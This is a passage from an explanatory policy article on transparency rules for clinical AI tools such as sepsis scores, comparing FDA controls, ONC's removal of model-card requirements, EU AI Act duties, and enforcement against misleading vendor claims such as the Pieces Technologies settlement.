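No control requires a vendor to prove that an explanation improves decisions. The clinical test compares the device's results with a diagnosis, not clinicians who see the bars with clinicians who don't. The human factors test comes closest, but it covers only operating the device and reading its results. The order also does not require proof that the score itself improves decisions or outcomes.

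One argument for keeping the law as it stands is that some vendors might remove the bars if every display needed its own experiment, and nurses would then lose a quick way to spot a mistyped respiratory rate. A narrower rule would require the experiment only from companies that advertise that their explanations improve decisions. The ImmunoScore experiment sketched earlier would be a modest requirement for such a company.

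### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December

Separate US rules cover software for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, known as *source attributes* or a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, training data, validation, performance and known limits, and the plan for monitoring it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applies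 to tools supplied as part of certified software. It therefore covers a sepsis model built into the record system more clearly than one a hospital buys separately.

ONC is now abolishing the requirement through its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the model cards up to date. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria, so it is not the cost of the model cards alone.

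According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in the earlier proposal.

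Most of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the main readers were a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams, not clinicians. This seems the better argument, because a purchasing committee can use a validation result even if clinicians never read it. A lack of demonstrated clinical utility is also an odd reason to drop the cards when SHAP bars have the same weakness and remain a selling point.

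Nonalgorithmic argues that for tools outside the FDA's device review, the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum. This slightly overstates the gap, because such a tool is exempt only if it meets the independent-review criterion, and the FDA recommends describing the data and validation to meet it. But the vendor decides whether its tool qualifies, and nobody has to check before the tool goes on sale. The article also recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and ask for them again with every update, which is sound advice.

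### Facts about the model, reasons for the score

A model card and a biomarker ranking are both called transparency, but they answer different questions.

| Question | Model card | Explanation of one score |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developers test the model on patients like this one? | Yes, if it describes the test patients | No answer |
| How often is a high score a false alarm? | Yes, if it reports validation results | No answer |
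| Which measurement moved this patient's score most? | No answer | Yes |
| Is an important result missing for this patient? | No answer | Only if the display lists missing inputs |
| Does this patient need antibiotics? | No answer | No answer |

If the validation data include only a handful of patients who take drugs that suppress the immune system, a physician treating such a patient has good reason to give the score less weight. The physician could learn this from a model card but not from the bars. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software should prefer the model card if it can have only one of the two, because the hospital can use the validation results to estimate how many of its own patients the model would misclassify.

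### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers both kinds of information but is much more specific about the model card. A sepsis model would normally count as *high-risk* under the Act, because EU device law requires an outside body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A vendor therefore has no explicit duty to attach a SHAP list, although lawyers could argue about how interpretable the output must be.

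Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, and override it. Neither article requires a comparison of decisions made with and without an explanation, and the FDA's special controls don't either.

Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation using the AI, such as a hospital, must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers listed uses, including emergency patient triage, but a product does not qualify just because it is a medical device. A list of 22 SHAP values would be a poor answer because it doesn't explain how the doctor used the score.

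Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to a sepsis model sold as a medical device. For the listed uses, including triage, the original date was 2 August 2026, and the Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

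### Who acts against misleading claims?

Several US authorities can act against a vendor that exaggerates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, state attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and the FDA can act against false or misleading device labeling.

The best-known health AI case concerns a claim about accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarise patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

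Under the settlement, Pieces has to define any such metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor verify its claims. It also has to tell customers the product's known limits and what kinds of data or models it used for training. The state thus required much of what a model card contains, but only from one company and only after hospitals had bought the product.

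A claimed error rate is easier to challenge than the word "transparent", which has no agreed measure. Prenosis's statement that its display reveals how the software used each parameter is more specific, but the company could defend it with the SHAP values. The claim most open to challenge is that explanations lead to better decisions or outcomes. Under long-standing FTC policy, advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. For this claim, the obvious basis would be a comparison of clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation.
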